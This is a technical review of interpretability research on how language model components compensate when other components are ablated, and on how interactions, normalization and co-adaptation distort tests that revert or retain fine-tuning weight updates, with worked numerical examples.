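Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50, so normalization alone has restored 0.19. If the stream becomes 5% shorter, the ratio is about 1.053 and the two terms cancel, so the head would appear to contribute nothing.

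Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream gets shorter because the output of a head with a large direct effect usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, since other components are predicting the same token. Removing that output takes away some of the stream's length in the shared direction, and a substitute output from an unrelated passage is unlikely to restore it.

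They measured the ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. It was above one on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, on 99% when they used the head's average output, and on every token when they used zeros. Zeroing the output of another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. No later head or MLP could have caused this, so the choice of ablation produced some of the apparent repair.

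Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers across several models, normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They subtracted the changes in all later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalization. They then averaged the restored shares, again using only each head's top 2% of tokens and limiting each share to between 0 and 100%.

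They warn against treating the 30% as a precise measurement. Because of the cap, an average of 30% could mean that normalization restores about a third of the loss on every token, or that it restores more than the entire loss on 30% of tokens and little on the rest. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be half of the self-repair.

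How much normalization matters also depends on the score. Rescaling raises all positive logits by the same proportion, so the gap between two tokens grows only by that proportion. In the example above, a rival token with a logit of 8 would gain 0.16 from the same rescaling, and the correct token's lead would grow by only 0.04. For the 3.56-logit margin in the name task, a ratio of 1.02 would add about 0.07. A test that compares two answers should therefore show less repair from normalization than one that tracks a single logit.

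Later results fit this. Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between "true" and "false" answers in four newer models and found that renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited. They replaced a component's activation with its value on a matching statement of the opposite truth value. Unlike removing an output, this does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. In the name task, Gong and colleagues held the normalization divisors at their original values throughout the network. The backup heads still kept about 80% of the importance they had gained after the name movers were removed, so normalization cannot be the main reason they appear as backups.

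### Why networks have this property

Compensation for a removed head is puzzling because language models never lose a head in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, since a second head that can copy the right name is useful if training keeps switching off parts of the network.

The Chinchilla model compensated without dropout, and evidence from other models also indicates that dropout is not necessary. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Llama-7B, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that the developers of LLaMA report no use of dropout.

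Testing whether dropout increases compensation requires models that differ only in how much dropout they received. *Drop Dropout* trained sets of such models, including Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, to compare their general abilities. It also found that models trained without dropout were easier to edit. This would make sense if dropout spreads a function over more components, but it isn't direct evidence about compensation, because editing changes what a model has learned, while ablation removes a head during one run.

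McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a working component, and that a network with a spare would lose less when this happens. They call this "natural dropout". On this view, the spare is useful during training and simply remains in the finished model. They mention superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, as another possible cause, but they tested neither idea.

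Some of the compensation would occur even if training had never favoured robustness. The effect of normalization follows from dividing by the stream's length. Copy suppression has a use in normal operation. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of L10H7 turns GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. A head that restrains confident predictions suppresses less when an ablation weakens the prediction. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had learned to self-repair, but after finding the normalization effect they came to suspect that many instances are side effects of putting a network into a state it never normally enters.

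Backup heads are harder to explain as side effects, because they add the missing answer themselves. Rushing and Nanda suggest an account called iterative inference, in which many layers act to reduce the remaining error in the stream's current prediction, rather than each having a fixed place in a long chain of steps. Several heads may be able to copy a name when one is needed. The earliest would copy it and leave a signal that this has been done, so the later ones would do little. If the earliest is ablated, the name would still be missing when the stream reaches the next capable head, which could then copy it.

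The behaviour of the backup name movers supports this account. McDougall and colleagues found that the backups attend less to a name when an earlier head has copied it. Rushing and Nanda report that on ordinary text the backups sometimes copy names without any ablation. When they gave the backups the earlier version of the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began copying names too. The backups seem to be ordinary name movers that usually run after other heads have already copied the name.

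Rushing and Nanda also tested whether heads respond to their own output. They recorded a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the same head reads, and ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, and the reduction grew with the amount they added, as expected if the head's output signalled that its task was complete. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two responses. This explanation does not predict which heads will respond in which way.

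Rushing and Nanda also point to tasks that do not seem to be shared in this way. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" belong to a sequence of specific steps, and it is hard to see how a later layer could redo that work. They also had the impression that models do not compensate for the loss of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed last time. Gong and colleagues' later results cast some doubt on this, because when they removed a set of induction heads in eight other models, further induction heads became more important. Iterative inference may therefore apply more widely than Rushing and Nanda thought, but its "done" signal has still not been identified, and the most obvious candidate had little effect on the backup heads.

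## Whether compensation is triggered by an ablation or present beforehand

The name "backup head" suggests a component that does nothing until another one fails. Gong and colleagues make this idea precise with a constructed example. Let $q$ be 1 while the main component works and 0 once an experimenter removes it, and let $b$ be the backup's activity, which is 1 throughout. Together they add

$$q + (1-q)\,b$$

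to the right answer's score. While the main component works, the backup contributes nothing and ablating it has no effect. After the removal, it supplies the whole amount. No measurement of single components in the intact model could tell such a backup from a component that is irrelevant to the task.

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued instead that, in most cases, a compensating component constantly opposes an earlier component's signal, in proportion to the signal's strength. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair. If they are right, anti-erasure is the general explanation rather than one mechanism among several.

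An ordinary ablation cannot show whether compensation was triggered or already present, because it compares only two states, with and without the signal. Telling them apart requires weakening the signal gradually. A component that switches on in response should stay at its resting level until the signal falls below some threshold, while the output of a component that already opposed the signal should shrink steadily from the start.

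### A scale for the strength of a signal

Ahmad and colleagues had the model read a statement and answer "true" or "false". They paired each known fact with a false version that differed only in the final detail, such as a wrong city, and kept the pairs for which the model judged both statements correctly. The score is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

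Suppose one neuron carries much of the difference between true and false. Let $a$ be its activation on the statement shown and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. The experimenter then sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it has the midpoint value, which favours neither answer, and at −1 it has its value for the opposite statement. For example, if the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. When the model reads the true statement, $\lambda = +½$ gives an activation of 5 and $\lambda = −1$ gives 2.

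Holding the neuron at the chosen $\lambda$ is the first of two nested interventions. In the second, the experimenter replaces a later component's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement. For that partner run, the experimenter sets the first neuron equally far from the midpoint on the other side. The component's contribution $E$ is the score before this replacement minus the score after it. $E$ is positive if the component was supporting the right answer and negative if it was opposing it. Because $E$ includes the effects of whatever the rest of the network does with the component's output, it can also include contributions that a direct effect misses.

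Repeating this at several values of $\lambda$ shows how the later component responds. Ahmad and colleagues propose that the response is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term is what the component contributes when the earlier neuron is neutral, using information from other routes. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component's contribution depends on the earlier neuron. A component with a positive slope is called a relay, because it passes the signal on, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight.

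The table compares a counterweight with a component that switches on below neutral. The numbers are invented.

| Setting of the earlier neuron, λ | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, −0.2 − 0.6λ | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Component that switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |

Both contributions rise by 1.2 logits between the normal setting and full reversal, so the compensation would look the same in both to an experimenter who recorded only that rise. At neutral, the counterweight's contribution has already risen by 0.6 logits, but it still works against the right answer.

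### What happens as the signal weakens

Ahmad and colleagues ran the experiment on four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. One neuron in the Llama model and two in each of the others carried much of the signal for the answer. Reversing these core neurons lowered the combined score on true and false statements by 52.7% to 56.6%. Reversal both removes evidence for the right answer and adds evidence for the wrong one, so setting the neurons to neutral would probably lower the score much less.

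To find components that might respond, they searched the weights for neurons and parts of attention heads that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". They fixed this selection before changing any activations. The core neurons could influence 81 of the selected components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 negative and 16 positive), seven had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

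One of the clearest cases is a late neuron in Gemma that promotes the word "wrong". In the unedited model, it lowers the score by 1.42 logits on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. With the core reversed, it raises the score by 0.47 and 0.61, which is 31% and 22% of the remaining score. The strongest counterweight in Qwen still lowers the score when the core is reversed. On true statements, the reduction shrinks from 2.86 logits to 0.50, a larger change than Gemma's, but the neuron starts to raise the score only past full reversal.

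The evidence that these responses are linear is weaker than the evidence that they are gradual. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at $\lambda$ values of +1, 0 and −1, with a shared slope but separate intercepts for true and false statements. They then predicted the held-out contributions at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% of the variance in Mistral and about 90% in Llama and Qwen, with Gemma in between. But the held-out points lie between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would predict reasonably well. A curve through the three fitted points had only about a sixth of the line's squared error. The responses evidently curve a little, though allowing for this hardly changed the slopes.

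The count of 68 also comes from testing only the slope, so it shows that these components respond to the core but doesn't show that each response is linear.

If the slopes exist before any intervention, the weights should contain a trace of them. Ahmad and colleagues therefore compared the direction in which a core neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later component reads. Components with a closer match tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match does not show whether a component opposes the signal or relays it. It also predicts the component's contribution in the unedited model about as well as it predicts the slope. The match is therefore good evidence of an existing connection, but it cannot isolate the slope.

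The tracked counterweights also responded in the pretrained versions of all four models. In Mistral, they restored about a quarter of the lost score before instruction tuning and 8% to 11% after it. The score was about seven times larger after tuning, so the smaller percentage does not mean that they restored less in absolute terms. In Llama, two neurons opposed the answer weakly before instruction tuning and more strongly after it. Tuning seems to have adjusted opposition that was already there.

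### The same test on the name task

Ahmad and colleagues had tested only one task, true-or-false judgments, using components they chose themselves. They therefore repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with the indirect object task, using the published circuit. They made the pairs by swapping the names in each sentence and treated two of the name movers as the core.

Seven of the ten later heads that the core could influence followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the largest slope, at −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. Most of the other six were backup heads. The size of a head's slope could be predicted from how closely the name movers' output matched its query weights, but not from the match with its key or value weights. This fits the earlier finding that the name movers affect where the backups attend.

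Two of the three remaining heads hardly responded. The third, L11H10, is the other negative name mover, and its response fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that L10H7 was interfering, since L11H10 receives much of the name movers' signal through it. When they also set L10H7 to its value on the swapped sentence, L11H10's response curve became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled, which showed that L10H7's compensation had been masking most of L11H10's response.

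The test is small, and some of its classifications are fragile. Without the measurement from the unedited model, two of the seven heads no longer pass, and one head passes even though it sits too early for the core to affect it.

### Why the replacement value changes the result

Every ablation that replaces a neuron's activation with some value $v$ also has a place on the scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

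For the invented neuron with activations of 6 and 2, the usual methods land in very different places.

| Replacement | Value | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Average over the dataset | 4.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Value from another true statement | 5.8 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Value from another false statement | 2.2 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Value from unrelated text | 0.4 | −1.8 | +1.8 |

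All of these edits give the neuron the same value on both statements, so it no longer distinguishes them. But they change its value by different amounts, and later components respond to that change. On the true statement, zeroing the neuron moves it well past the value it normally takes on the false one. On the false statement, zeroing exaggerates the neuron's normal signal, so a later component that counteracts this signal would oppose the right answer more than before.

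Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the dataset contains as many true statements as false ones. On a single pair it can still be extreme, because $\lambda$ becomes large when the contrast $\Delta$ in its denominator is small. In the four larger models, $|\lambda|$ reached 5.1. In the name task, mean-ablating one name mover gave a $\lambda$ outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the other name mover.

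Resample ablation has the least predictable effect. If the replacements come from the same task, each draw either leaves the signal nearly intact or nearly reverses it, depending on the type of statement the replacement came from. This may explain some of the scatter in earlier self-repair results, such as the variation between replacements in the Chinchilla model. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because prompts also differ in how much the ablated component contributed.

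The choice of ablation method can change which components look important. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by how much damage ablating each one did, then checked where the eight known backup heads ranked. With zero ablation, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 75% with mean ablation and 69% with resampling.

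Rushing and Nanda warn more generally that an ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce and that training never optimized the model to handle. They suggest avoiding zero ablation especially, though its effect varies between heads. For one head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, replacing the output with zero, its average or its value on another passage changed the final normalization by similar amounts, but for another head zero had a much larger effect.

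Keeping $\lambda$ between −1 and +1 solves only part of this problem. It keeps the neuron's value within the range that the two statements produce, but the network's overall state can still be unnatural, because the neuron may signal "false" while the rest of the network is processing a true statement. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off and only ten of the 68 components kept responding linearly, so a drastic ablation may trigger less compensation than the slope predicts.

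### Three figures for normalization

The studies also seem to disagree about how much of the compensation comes from the final normalization, but much of the difference arises because they use different denominators.

| Study | Intervention | Normalization's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | About 30% | The head's direct effect on the correct token |
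| Gong and colleagues | Zero the three name movers | About 20% | The growth in the backup heads' importance |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Move the core neurons towards, or past, their values on the opposite statement | At most 4.5% | The change in one later neuron's contribution |

The interventions affect the length of the residual stream differently. If $h$ is the stream, $\omega$ the direction in which a neuron writes and $\Delta a$ the change in its activation, the new squared length is

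$$\lVert h + \Delta a\,\omega\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,\Delta a\,(h\cdot\omega) + \Delta a^2\lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

Removing an output that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the middle term negative, so the stream usually gets shorter. A swap also makes the middle term negative, but it replaces the output with an opposing one, and the last term grows with the square of the change. For true statements in Gemma and Qwen, a full reversal left the length almost unchanged. Pushing the core far beyond reversal made the stream 8% to 12% longer, and normalization then weakened the remaining contributions.

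Normalization is also an unlikely explanation for what Ahmad and colleagues measured. If a neuron contributes −2 logits and normalization scales everything up by 5% because the residual stream is shorter, the contribution becomes −2.1, but rescaling cannot make it positive. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, by contrast, most of the effect comes from rescaling the correct token's whole logit, which is not included in the contribution of a single later neuron.

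The 4.5% is therefore not an upper bound on how much of a lost score normalization can restore. The check covered only one neuron in each of three models, excluding Mistral, and the 4.5% came from a setting far beyond full reversal. At full reversal, the largest share was 0.6%. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters when an experimenter removes an output, so their result is compatible with the earlier 30%.

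### What remains of the switching-on reading

The two readings are more similar than their names suggest. In Gong and colleagues' constructed example, the backup contributes $(1-q)\,b$. If the main component loses half its strength, so that $q$ is 0.5, the backup supplies exactly the missing half. The "dormant" backup's contribution therefore grows linearly with any loss of strength in the main component. It looks dormant only because its contribution is zero in the intact model, where $q$ is 1.

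A component with a negative slope does not always oppose the right answer. One part of an attention head in Mistral counts as a counterweight, yet according to its fitted line it adds 0.22 logits to the score in the unedited model and 0.30 at neutral. The backup heads in the name task also supported the right name before the name movers were removed, and supported it more strongly afterwards. "Released opposition" is a rather strained description of such components, and the evidence better supports a graded response.

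Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backups contributed more with each name mover removed. They also ranked heads in the intact model by how closely the size of each head's output tracked that of the name movers, and this identified the known backups almost as reliably as their ablation method did.

It is still unknown whether other components have a real threshold. Ahmad and colleagues tested only components whose outputs they could read as words about truth. Their search marked 6,310 of these in Qwen alone, and the experiment covered 16 that the core could influence. They could easily have missed a component that has no readable output or that responds only after several others fail. They also say they cannot rule out a component that has almost no connection to the core in normal operation and activates only after an ablation. For the components tested so far, though, a response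 that exists before the ablation is the better explanation.

The difference matters for small edits. Ahmad and colleagues changed activations, not weights, so what follows is an inference from their result. Reverting a small fine-tuning update will often move a component only a short way along the scale. Suppose it lowers the invented neuron's activation on the true statement from 6 to 5.6, which moves $\lambda$ from +1 to +0.8. If moving the neuron all the way to neutral would remove 2 logits before compensation, this smaller move would remove 0.4. A counterweight with a slope of −0.6 would restore 0.12 logits after the smaller move and 0.6 after the full one, which is 30% of the loss in both cases.

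A component with a threshold might not respond at all to so small a change. But if compensation is mostly gradual, a smaller edit reduces the loss and the repair together, and the reversion test remains just as misleading in relative terms. A small change in the weights can also cause a large move on the scale. If fine-tuning created the neuron's distinction between true and false, reverting the update would take the neuron all the way to neutral.

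## How compensation distorts the result of reverting a weight update

The evidence on compensation comes mostly from ablations. We can see how compensation distorts a reversion test by dividing the fine-tuning update into groups of weight changes and considering how well the model would perform with each combination of groups applied.

### Reversion cost and retention gain

Let $f(S)$ be the model's score on some test when only the updates in the set $S$ are applied and every other weight has its pretrained value. Divide the whole update into two groups, A and B. Then $f(\varnothing)$ is the pretrained model's score and $f(AB)$ is the fine-tuned model's. The model gets no further training between combinations. *Neuron Shapley* (2020), which scores parts of a network in much the same way, skips retraining because of the compute it takes.

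Reverting A leaves only B's updates in place, so A's reversion cost is

$$\text{cost}(A) = f(AB) - f(B)$$

Retaining A means applying its updates alone to the pretrained model. The retention gain is

$$\text{gain}(A) = f(A) - f(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is the improvement from both groups together minus the improvements from each one separately, which simplifies to

$$I = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

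Subtracting the gain from the cost gives

$$\text{cost}(A) - \text{gain}(A) = f(AB) - f(B) - f(A) + f(\varnothing) = I$$

Swapping A and B doesn't change $I$, so the performance lost by reverting B differs from the performance gained by keeping only B by the same amount. Reversion and retention agree only when the interaction is zero. Reversion gives the smaller number when the interaction is negative and the larger number when it is positive. Gong and colleagues define interactions by damage instead of performance, which reverses the sign. The extra damage from ablating name movers and backup heads together is positive in their formula and would be negative in this one.

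Reverting A and retaining B are the same edit, so

$$\text{cost}(A) + \text{gain}(B) = f(AB) - f(\varnothing)$$

If reverting A loses little of the improvement, B's updates can therefore supply nearly all of it, but this result does not depend on $f(A)$. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, in which researchers find that changing some components is enough to change a behaviour and then describe those components as the mechanism, although others might have been enough too.

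### Two updates that replace or require each other

Two invented cases show how far apart the tests can be. In both, fine-tuning raises the score from 20 to 90.

| | Substitutes | Joint requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 20 | 20 |
| A's updates alone | 80 | 25 |
| B's updates alone | 85 | 22 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |
| Cost of reverting A | 90 − 85 = 5 | 90 − 22 = 68 |
| Gain from retaining A | 80 − 20 = 60 | 25 − 20 = 5 |
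| Interaction | −55 | 63 |

When A and B are substitutes, reverting A lowers the score by 5 points and reverting B lowers it by 10. These drops add up to 15 points, although the full improvement is 70. In the joint-requirement case, the drops are 68 and 65 points, which add up to 133, more than the full improvement. The drops can be read as shares of the improvement only if the interaction between A and B is zero.

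Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same contrast with logic gates. If either of two inputs is enough to produce a component's output (an OR gate), corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one when both are corrupted recovers the output. If the component needs both inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either breaks the output, and restoring only one does nothing. They suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. Reversion tests can therefore miss updates that can substitute for each other, and retention tests can miss updates that work only together.

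Testing the groups one after another can distort the result further, because whichever substitute is reverted last looks essential. Reverting A first lowers performance by 5 points, and if A stays reverted, reverting B lowers it by another 65. In the opposite order, reverting B lowers it by 10 points and reverting A by another 60. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in a search that restores the inputs of an AND gate one at a time and discards any that seem to have no effect. The first input looks irrelevant, so the search finds only the second.

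An obvious compromise is to average the cost and the gain. With two groups this average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players:

$$\phi(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gain}(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{cost}(A)$$

For the substitutes, A receives (60 + 5)/2 = 32.5 points and B receives (65 + 10)/2 = 37.5, which correctly add up to 70. For the joint requirement, the values are 36.5 and 33.5. The two pairs are similar, even though either update alone would nearly suffice in the first case and neither is much use alone in the second. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives a starker example with two identical models. Each scores 1 alone and both together still score 1, so each receives half the credit, which doesn't show that either model could be dropped without lowering the score.

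The interaction can also hide dependence between A and B. According to *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024), it measures synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel. Suppose half the questions on a test behave like the substitutes above and half like the joint requirement. The average scores are 52.5 with A alone and 53.5 with B alone, and the interaction is only 4. Reverting A lowers the score by 36.5 points, and retaining only A raises it by 32.5. Because these results are close, an experimenter would conclude that A and B work independently, which is false for every question on the test.

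### What can compensate after a reversion

After a reversion, even a later component that still has its pretrained weights can respond, because its input has changed.

*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) indicates how much of an update's effect can depend on later MLPs. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. When the experimenters intervened on one block's output at a time, MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect and attention for 41.6%. The MLP share ranged from 57.3% to 59.5% across four datasets (Chinese, English, code and dialogue). Updates to the query, key and value weights change what attention adds to the residual stream, and later MLPs transform that output.

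However, pretrained components cannot restore a new skill by themselves. If they could, the pretrained model would already have had the skill, and $f(\varnothing)$ would be high. They can restore it only by using something the remaining updates provide. For example, B's updates might write the answer into the residual stream at an early layer, and an unmodified backup head might copy it once A's head no longer does.

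Unmodified components can also hide part of an update's effect from both tests. Suppose A's update makes a head add 2 logits to the right answer, and a pretrained neuron always cancels 30% of that. Retaining A then raises the score by 1.4 logits, and reverting A lowers it by the same amount. The interaction is zero and the two tests agree, although the head's direct effect is 2 logits. Both tests would therefore miss steady cancellation of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues found. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is then unclear what the "true effect" of a component is. The right answer is 1.4 if the question is what the update adds to the model's behaviour, and 2 if the question is what the updated head does.

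Other weight updates may have changed the compensating component itself, as instruction tuning did in Ahmad and colleagues' Llama model. Suppose B's update strengthens the neuron in the example so that it cancels 50% of A's contribution instead of 30%. Reverting A then removes only 1 logit, because the neuron was already cancelling the other half. Retaining A alone still adds 1.4, because reverting B returns the neuron to its pretrained strength. The interaction is therefore −0.4 even though B contains no second copy of the skill.

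Normalization can also compensate for a weight edit, both at the end of the network and before most later layers. But Rushing and Nanda's 30% estimate may not apply to such edits, because it comes from replacing the output of whole heads, and what a head learned during fine-tuning may point in a different direction from the rest of its output. A small change at right angles to the residual stream barely affects the stream's length, so normalization would restore almost nothing.

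### Three explanations for the same small drop

Compensation is only one possible reason why reverting A's updates might barely lower the metric. B's updates may already have been supplying the same information as A's, in which case no component has to change what it does. The metric may also have reached its ceiling. The table shows how all three could occur on a single test question. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, so the model answers correctly when the margin is positive.

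| | Pretrained margin | A alone | B alone | Both | Output of B's component when A is reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's component responds | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Rises from 0 to 3 |
| A and B overlap | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Stays at 3 |
| Accuracy is at its ceiling | −2 | +1 | +1 | +4 | Stays at 3 |

In every row, the model answers wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly with either or both updates, so reverting A does not change accuracy. In the overlap row, a later component receives both signals but can add at most 3 logits, and either signal alone is enough to reach that maximum. In the last row, each update adds 3 logits regardless of the other, so the interaction in the margin is 4 − 1 − 1 + (−2) = 0 and A accounts for half the improvement. A looks dispensable there only because margins of 1 and 4 both count as correct answers.

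Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows a similar distinction from philosophy, between overdetermination and preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together and either alone would have broken the bottle, the break is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock hits first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. In both cases, the bottle still breaks if one throw is removed. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. According to Mueller, overdetermination had not been demonstrated in large language models as of 2024, and causes in a network usually have additive effects.

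Effects usually add up, but not always, so the metric is worth checking early when they don't. Liao and colleagues found one reversion that left their chart model's accuracy unchanged while its average margin fell by a fifth. Probabilities can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on where it starts.

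A threshold can also make a correct answer depend on having both of two updates, even when their effects on the logits simply add. If the pretrained margin is −4 and each update adds 3, the margin is −1 with either update alone and +2 with both, so the model answers correctly only when both are present. Accuracy can therefore understate the effect of reverting an update on easy questions and overstate it on hard ones in the same test.

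For this reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences, but these can mislead too, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately pushes its scores closer together. In a retention test, the pretrained model may strongly prefer the wrong answer, with a margin of, say, −2. If fine-tuning raises the margin to +4, an update that merely scrambles the model until the margin is zero would appear to recover a third of the improvement. Checking the right answer's own logit as well as the margin can help detect this.

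### When reversion overstates a role

Most of the errors so far make an update look less important than it is, but reverting an update can also make it look more important. Training adjusts all the updated weights together, so each weight's new value suits a network that has the other new values. Reverting one group of weights may do damage that has little to do with the skill that group carries.

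For example, suppose A's update helps with a task but also raises the score of "yes" by 4 logits on every question, and B's update lowers it by 4 to compensate. If we revert A, B still lowers the score of "yes" by 4, so the model is now biased against "yes" and gets questions wrong that it answered correctly before fine-tuning. If its score on the task falls to 5, the reversion cost is 85, although fine-tuning improved the score by only 70. A reversion cost larger than the entire improvement is a convenient warning sign, because it means $f(B)$ must be lower than $f(\varnothing)$, so the remaining updates do harm on their own.

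Researchers call this mutual dependence co-adaptation. *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization* (2019) describes how it arises when hidden neurons keep delivering particular signal patterns during training, so that the weights receive closely tied updates. The classic evidence comes from *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), which cut an eight-layer image network in two, kept the lower layers and trained new upper layers for the same task. Performance did not suffer when only the first layer was kept, but it fell after cuts further up because the new upper layers could not relearn alone how to work with the features below them. The dependence was weaker between the last few layers.

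This result may not apply directly to fine-tuning. The new upper layers in that experiment started from random weights, while a reverted layer returns to weights that worked well with its neighbours before fine-tuning. However, those upper layers had a chance to adapt, which the network does not get in a reversion test.

The older tests that reversion is based on have the same ambiguity. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reset one layer of a trained network at a time to its value at the start of training, or at an intermediate stage, and measured performance without retraining. The reset weights had never been used with the trained layers that now supplied their inputs. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) applied this method to fine-tuned image models and concluded that the layers whose reversion did the most damage had undergone critical changes. That may be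 true, but reverting a layer could also do damage because its neighbours had changed so much that its old weights no longer fitted them.

Co-adaptation affects retention in the opposite direction, because the retained updates lose the other updates they were trained with. Panigrahi and colleagues found that training only a language model's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, worked about as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks they compared. But when they kept only the bias updates from a fully fine-tuned model, little of the skill survived. Biases can evidently carry the skill when nothing else is trained, but the bias updates from full fine-tuning are not enough without the other updates.

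*How Do DiTs Denoise?* (2026) copied groups of jointly trained updates into the original versions of several image generators. Copying the query and key updates left the pictures looking much like the original model's, while copying the value, output and MLP updates together made them look more like the fine-tuned model's. According to the paper, swapping co-adapted components can disrupt the images altogether. The pictures stayed recognizable, which suggests that the query and key weights are fairly compatible with both versions, but their updates may still contribute substantially in the fine-tuned model, where they act together with the others.

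There is also some evidence that co-adaptation is often mild. If the rest of the network came to depend heavily on certain updates, freezing those weights from the start should work better than training them and reverting them afterwards. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) compared the two approaches when fine-tuning models on English mathematics and found that training all the weights and then reverting some of them gave better results across the models tested. So any harm from removing those updates was smaller than the benefit of having had more weights to train.

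The paper infers that many of the updates are unnecessary because they are either noisy or redundant. Reverting a noisy update loses nothing, but a redundant update may be one of two that can substitute for each other, and reverting both could destroy the skill.

### When retention works through an unused path

A large retention gain shows that a group of updates, A, can improve the pretrained model. Even if the gain is measured perfectly, the same updates may not have the same effect in the fine-tuned model, where B's updates may block or bypass the route through which A's would act. That route stays open when A is applied alone.

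The best-studied examples of this problem come from activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how copying one direction of an activation from another run can activate a path that was inactive in both runs. To illustrate the argument, suppose an activation is (4, 0) on one prompt and (0, 0) on another, and the rest of the network uses only the second number. The difference in the first number then has no effect on the output, and the path through the second number is inactive on both prompts because that number is zero.

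Now copy only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the activations, (4, 0), has length $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patched activation becomes

$$(0,0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2,2)$$

The second number is now 2, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. Copying the entire activation gives (4, 0), which has no effect. An experimenter who saw only the first result might conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information that distinguishes the prompts.

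Makelov and colleagues found real cases of patching opening a dormant path, both in GPT-2 Small and in factual recall. In the name task, they found a direction inside an MLP layer that appeared to encode the names' positions, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. Such an edit can therefore implant a fact by opening a dormant path, whether or not the model stored the fact in those weights. This would explain why editing a fact can succeed at places where other tests indicate the fact is not stored.

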